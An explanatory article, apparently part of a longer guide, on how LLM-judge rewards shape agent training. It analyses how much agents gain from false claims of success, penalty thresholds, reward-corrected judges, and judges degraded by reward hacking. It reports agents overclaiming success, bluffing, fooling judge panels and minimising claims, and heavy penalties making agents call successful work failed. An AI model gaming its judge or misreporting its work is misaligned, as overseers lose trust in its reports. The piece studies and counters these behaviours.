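Agent-as-a-Verifier takes tens of minutes to check one recorded attempt, which the agent produced in about three minutes. At 20 minutes each, checking the 16,000 attempts that Mehta and colleagues used to train their customer-support agent would take more than 5,300 hours of running time, although many checks could run at once. A program written in advance to read the environment's state needs no model calls, so it is usually a better choice for tasks a developer plans to run thousands of times.

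## What happens when the verdict is used as a training reward?

If a judge passes failed runs more often when the agent claims success, training rewards those claims and makes them more common. Hiding the agent's report removes this reward but doesn't teach the agent to admit failure. A large enough penalty for false claims can teach this, though truthful agents then lose some reward when their claims are wrongly flagged as false. A weak judge tends to become less accurate during training, because the agent learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

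### What a false claim is worth

Consider an agent that has failed a task and has only its closing message left to write. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0. Let s be the chance that the judge passes the run if the agent claims success, and h the chance if the agent admits failure. The false claim then adds

s − h

to the expected reward. If the judge passes 40% of false successes and 5% of honest failures, the claim is worth 0.35. GRPO preserves this difference, because it subtracts the same group average from both rewards.

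The two rates must be measured on the same failures with different messages. Judges score failures the agent admitted below failures it claimed as successes, even when they can't read the agent's prose, so comparing ordinary runs would mix the effect of the words with the effect of the actions. Advani's rewriting test, in which false claims of success changed 24% of the verdicts, comes closer to this comparison. If all those verdicts changed from fail to pass, the false claims raised the pass rate by about 0.24.

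Full redaction makes s and h equal. The judge reads the same record whatever the agent wrote in its report, so a false claim earns no extra reward. This holds only if redaction removes every trace of the claim, including any copy the agent typed into a support ticket.

### Why hiding the report doesn't teach honesty

Once a false claim no longer increases the reward, the reward favours neither true nor false reports. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), from Stanford and Anthropic, trained small models on an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. The models could already report failed attempts when this training began. The reward depended only on whether the solution was correct, so the report had no effect on it, as under full redaction.

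The researchers repeated the training 20 times with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged more widely, from 26% to 90%. The starting model had admitted 68%, and ten of the trained models admitted more and ten admitted less. Depending on the run, between 9% and 28% of failures ended with a false claim of success. In most of the other unadmitted failures, the model stopped without comment.

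Very small differences could produce this spread. Splitting each training batch into different-sized pieces changes only how the computer rounds its calculations, yet the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85% across six such versions. In another test, Feng and colleagues restarted training ten times from the same halfway point with different random samples, and the final rates ranged from 11% to 88%, the widest spread of eight such tests.

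GRPO can also discourage honesty, because its update after a failed run makes a truthful admission at the end of that run less likely. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, shielding the admission from this update raised the admission rate by 19 points on average. Larger follow-ups did not show that shielding made the rate more consistent between runs.

Admission rates became much more consistent when the researchers instead penalised the model for drifting from its starting behaviour, applying the penalty only to failed answers in the correct format. However, the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved fewer puzzles. This method preserves honesty that a model already has, so it would do little for a developer whose agent overclaims before training. The models in these experiments had no tools and no long record to summarise, so an agent's admission rates could be quite different.

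### How large must a penalty be?

To favour honest failures, a developer can subtract a penalty P whenever a checker finds that the log contradicts a claim of success. If the checker catches a share d of false successes, the expected reward for a false success is s − dP. Admitting failure pays more when

P > (s − h) / d.

With pass rates of 40% and 5% and a detection rate of 70%, the penalty must exceed 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5. If a checker caught 97% of false successes, as SAURON did with doctored runs, a penalty of about 0.36 would be enough. If it caught only 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 1.75, which is more than the reward for a successful task.

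Cancelling the reward of every run the checker catches may still leave false successes better rewarded than honest failures. If detection doesn't depend on the judge's verdict, a checker that catches 70% of false successes leaves 30% of those the judge passed with their reward. A false success then receives 0.12 on average, compared with 0.05 for an honest failure. Cancellation alone would work only if the checker caught more than 87.5% of false successes.

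False alarms raise the minimum penalty because they also affect agents that admit failure. An honest failure report can contain other claims, such as "I searched all your bookings", and the checker may wrongly flag one. If it flags a share f of truthful reports, the condition becomes

P > (s − h) / (d − f).

FaithDetector's error rate implied a 13% chance of raising a false alarm on a truthful report with six claims. At that rate, the smallest penalty that works rises from 0.5 to 0.61. If a checker flags truthful reports as often as false ones, no penalty will work.

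The next table shows the expected rewards with these rates, assuming that the judge passes 90% of true successes. The last column concerns an agent that doesn't know whether it succeeded. It gives the confidence above which claiming success pays more than reporting failure, if the judge passes 5% of runs reported as failures whatever the truth:

| Penalty | False success | Honest failure | True success | Confidence needed |
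|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.84 | None |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.77 | 21% |
| 3 | −1.70 | −0.34 | 0.51 | 62% |

A penalty of 3 strongly discourages false claims, but an airline agent that is 60% sure its refund went through would now earn more reward by telling the customer that the refund failed.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, observed a similar effect in real training runs. In their coding task, a model reads a Python function and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and supplies an input that makes it fail. A program checks the failing input, but the reward pays for "correct" without any check. On a buggy function, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns its reward b. The honest answer earns r only if the failing input works, which happens with probability p. The honest answer pays more on average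 when

pr / b > 1.

Tests of this rule covered seven combinations of model and task, including code, logic problems and maths questions that the model could decline to answer. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing most of the time. Runs below it usually did, unless the model's ability to find valid evidence improved fast enough for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing.

When the ratio was 3, both code models called about half of the correct functions buggy, which is like an agent reporting that its successful work failed. At a ratio of 2, the models recognised correct functions about as often as before training.

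When the penalty was just above the threshold, the model first bluffed more and only later recovered. It learned to answer "correct" for functions without bugs, where that is the right answer, and this made it give the same answer more often for other functions. An agent's true successes might likewise teach it to claim success after failures. If so, a penalty only slightly above the threshold could appear to fail early in training.

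### Training with and without the agent's responses

One experiment has trained separate agents with and without their responses visible to the judge. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) taught agents to operate a desktop computer, using a judge's verdicts as the reward. Their judge reads the request and every screenshot but not the agent's responses, because these may contain hallucinated claims of success. The judge votes four times on each run, and the run earns a reward only if all four votes are for success.

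To test these choices, the researchers labelled a sample of runs by hand and measured each version of the judge on it. They then trained an agent with each version and tested it on tasks in a web browser, an email program and a media player. The fourth column below follows from the published precision and recall:

| What the judge read | Precision | Recall of true successes | False passes per 100 true successes | Agent's success rate after training |
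|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 94 | 24.0% |
| Screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53 | 25.6% |
| Screenshots, with unanimous voting | 61.5% | 51.1% | 32 | 27.2% |

The responses helped the judge recognise more true successes but also raised the number of false passes by more than three-quarters, and the agent trained with that judge did worst. The best agent was trained with a judge that used unanimous voting, which reduced false passes but missed almost half of the true successes.

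Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives harm training more than false negatives. They argue that a reward points the agent to a specific behaviour to repeat, while a missed reward gives it less direction. The three results fit this explanation, but they are close together. In the paper's main tests, scores typically varied by about one percentage point between repeated evaluations, so the 1.6-point difference between the first two rows could be partly noise.

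The comparison measured how often the agents succeeded, but not how truthfully they described their failures. No published experiment appears to have measured how a visible self-report affects an agent's honesty after training.

*ZeroGUI* contains one related measurement. Its full test set has 369 tasks, including 30 impossible ones that the agent should answer with "FAIL". After training, the main agent succeeded more often on the possible tasks, but the published averages imply that its success rate on the impossible ones fell from roughly 90% to 70%. Hiding the agent's responses from the judge did not prevent this drop. The researchers suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge knew too little about the software to recognise an impossible task.

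In the smaller test with three applications, adding impossible tasks to the training set raised the share of impossible test tasks that the agent handled correctly from 22.1% to 41.3%. A developer who wants an agent to admit failure can therefore train it on some tasks where that is the right answer.

### Better evidence and corrected rewards

A judge that reads the environment state can provide a reward without relying on the agent's words at all. Shi and colleagues used their Interactive Reward Agent this way and compared it with the scripts that check each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work:

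| Training tasks | Source of the reward | OSWorld success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld tasks | Scripts | 34.9% |
| OSWorld tasks | Interactive Reward Agent | 34.0% |
| Generated tasks | Interactive Reward Agent | 33.5% |

Replacing the scripts lowered the score by less than one point. The last row is more useful to most developers, because nobody had written scripts for the generated tasks. But the comparison doesn't include the agent's score before training, so it doesn't show how much training with any of the three rewards improved the agent. It also doesn't include a screenshot judge, which would have shown whether reading the state made the reward better.

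Another approach is to keep an imperfect judge and adjust its rewards for known errors. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, first measure how often a judge passes failed runs (e₋) and how often it fails successful ones (e₊). They then replace the judge's reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

Suppose the judge passes 20% of failed runs and rejects 10% of successful ones. The corrected reward is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, for a pass and −0.2 / 0.7, or about −0.29, for a fail. Over many runs, failed runs average a reward of 0 and successful ones average 1, as they would with a perfect judge.

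The researchers tested this on three operating systems, with a judge that saw only the request and the final screenshot. These are the success rates when they trained a separate agent for each system:

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge's reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

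The correction added 5.1 points on average. With a single agent for all three systems, it added only about 1.6.

It isn't obvious why the correction should help. It subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, so the ranking of the runs stays the same. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes have no effect on this kind of training in expectation, although they can affect its stability in practice. In the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, the correction would cancel out. The gains may have come from the new scale of the rewards. They may also be due to chance, since the paper gives one result for each setup and no measure of variation.

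The correction also leaves the incentive for false claims in place. It subtracts the same amount whether the agent claimed success or admitted failure, then divides by a number below 1. With the error rates in the example, an advantage of 0.35 for false claims would grow to 0.5. A developer could remove this advantage by measuring the judge's errors separately for runs that claim success and runs that admit failure. Failed runs of both kinds would then receive an average reward of zero, but the developer would need labelled examples of each kind, and the error rates would have to stay the same as the agent learned.

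### What training does to a flawed judge

A judge's error rates are likely to change during training, because the agent produces more of whatever the judge rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in models that answer medical and scientific questions. One judge graded each answer against a rubric and supplied the reward. Three stronger judges from different companies graded the same answers but did not affect training.

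Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. This table shows the share of those credits that all three stronger judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

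By the end of training with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, most of the new credit the model was learning to earn did not reflect real progress. This did not show in the training reward, which kept rising. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

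The mistakes fell into a few groups, and their mix barely changed during training or between judges. Often a criterion had two parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only one. In other cases, the judge assumed the answer included something it never stated, or accepted a passage that was merely on the right topic. An airline agent could benefit from the first kind of mistake if a criterion required it to check a customer's eligibility and issue the refund, and it only checked eligibility.

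In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied a more extreme case, in which a model was its own judge. The model answered school maths problems, judged its answers without knowing the correct ones, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou prevented it from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When the model was instead rewarded for exactly matching the correct answers, its acceptance rate was not inflated in this way.

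Other judges were fooled too. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong answers. When the panel's verdict was used as the training reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge not used in training also became easier to fool. Unanimous voting improved *ZeroGUI*'s judge, but Zhou's results suggest that continued training can weaken that protection.

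What did help was making the judge answer the problem itself:

| Instruction to the judge | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Judge the answer shown | 91% |
| Recompute the answer and reject if unsure | 72% |
| Write down your own answer first, then compare | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the answer | About 1% |

Unlike the second instruction, the third forces the judge to commit to an answer before comparing it with the agent's. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the agent's answer and its verdict became the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three training runs.

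This works only if the judge can solve the problems, and the judge in the table solved 93% of them. In a coding test, a small judge that usually got the answer wrong did slightly worse when it had to commit to an answer first. An agent's judge can rarely repeat a whole task, but it can sometimes work out what the final state should contain before it reads the run. Agent-as-a-Verifier writes its acceptance criteria in advance for much the same reason, although nobody has tested whether that gives similar protection during training.

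The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true success rate can't exceed the share of runs that fail, so the gap has less room to grow when the agent fails less often. When Zhou let the models reason normally, they answered between 76% and 88% of the problems correctly, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. With another model, Gemma, the judge's pass rate became inflated in three of five repetitions, so inflation isn't inevitable.

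Both s and d in the penalty calculation can therefore change. Suppose that during training the judge's pass rate for false successes rises from 40% to 60%, and the checker's detection rate falls from 70% to 40%. Even without false alarms, the minimum penalty rises from 0.5 to about 1.4. A developer would need to label fresh runs from time to time and recalculate the penalty.

A developer can also change how the judge or the agent is trained. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), *WebRL* trains its judge on runs from the agent that the judge is currently grading. *SmartSnap* trains the agent to capture selected screenshots as evidence for its judge, which makes checking less work but gives the agent more control over what the judge sees. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's accuracy fell steadily when models were trained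 against an ordinary AI judge, but stayed stable when they were trained to debate in front of it. Keeping judges reliable under prolonged training is still an open challenge, according to the survey.

### Fewer and safer claims

Checking each claim against the log creates a different incentive if the score is an average. Suppose an agent makes eight claims and the checker confirms six, for a score of 75%. The agent could reach 100% by dropping the two false claims, which is what the developer wants. But it could also reach 100% by making a single safe claim, such as "I looked up your reservation", which tells the user almost nothing.

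Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, call this claim minimisation. Their agent designs machine-learning systems and explains its choices, for example by claiming that a certain input is important. To check that claim, a program removes the input, retrains the system and measures how much accuracy falls. If k of the agent's n claims matter and the average fall for those is m, the expected score is

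(k / n) × m.

Deleting a claim that doesn't matter leaves k unchanged and reduces n by one. With eight claims, that raises the score by a seventh. The program the researchers actually ran tests some claims together, so a deletion doesn't always have this effect.

The researchers then tried to provoke the behaviour. In a search loop, the agent proposed a design, received its scores and tried again. They increased the weight of the explanation score until it influenced the search over 100 times as much as it had in their original system. The number of claims did not fall significantly on any of six datasets. When they explained the scoring rule and told the agent to state fewer claims, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four datasets and hardly at all on the other two. The October 2026 test therefore found claim minimisation only when agents were instructed to do it.

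Lee and colleagues attribute the negative result largely to their setup. The feedback didn't include the number of claims, each search had at most 38 proposals, and the search never changed the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't have to work out the scoring rule, because training reinforces any report that happens to score well, including a shorter one. The test therefore gives little reassurance about training.

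In a further test, the agent could check some claims before submitting its explanation. On one dataset, its claims per proposal fell from 25.6 to 14.8. The share that passed inspection rose slightly, but the explanation score on new data fell by about half. Special scoring rules for small designs may explain some of that fall. Even so, letting an agent in training query the checker that sets its reward would be unwise.

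A fixed rubric can push the agent the other way. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Even with the stronger training judge, models trained on these rubrics wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Judges with the medical rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 86% of questions, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78%.

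The difference comes from who sets the number of items: an average rewards the agent for making fewer claims when it chooses how many to make, while a rubric that lists the required content rewards it for adding more. A developer could combine a fixed list of facts that the report must disclose, drawn from the task and the log, with a deduction for each false claim. The agent would then lose credit both for leaving out a failed test and for inventing a successful one. None of the experiments above tested this combination, and each extra truthful claim would still carry a small risk of being wrongly marked false.

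### Rewarding the admission itself

Some researchers train models to report their own faults through a separate channel. In OpenAI's "confession training", which Borg describes in *We're Teaching AI to Lie. These Researchers Built a Truth Serum*, a model assesses whether it followed its instructions and isn't penalised for admitting that it didn't. FaithDetector's developers recommend scoring the task and the report separately, which would also keep a model from being penalised for reporting a failure honestly.

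Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) gave agents a tool for reporting their own covert misbehaviour and trained them to use it (*Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, OpenAI's alignment blog). With GPT-4.1, this cut the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%. Training on misbehaviour that the researchers had requested also led agents to report unrequested misbehaviour. An ordinary false claim of success may be harder to address this way, because an agent that misread an error message hasn't detected anything to report.
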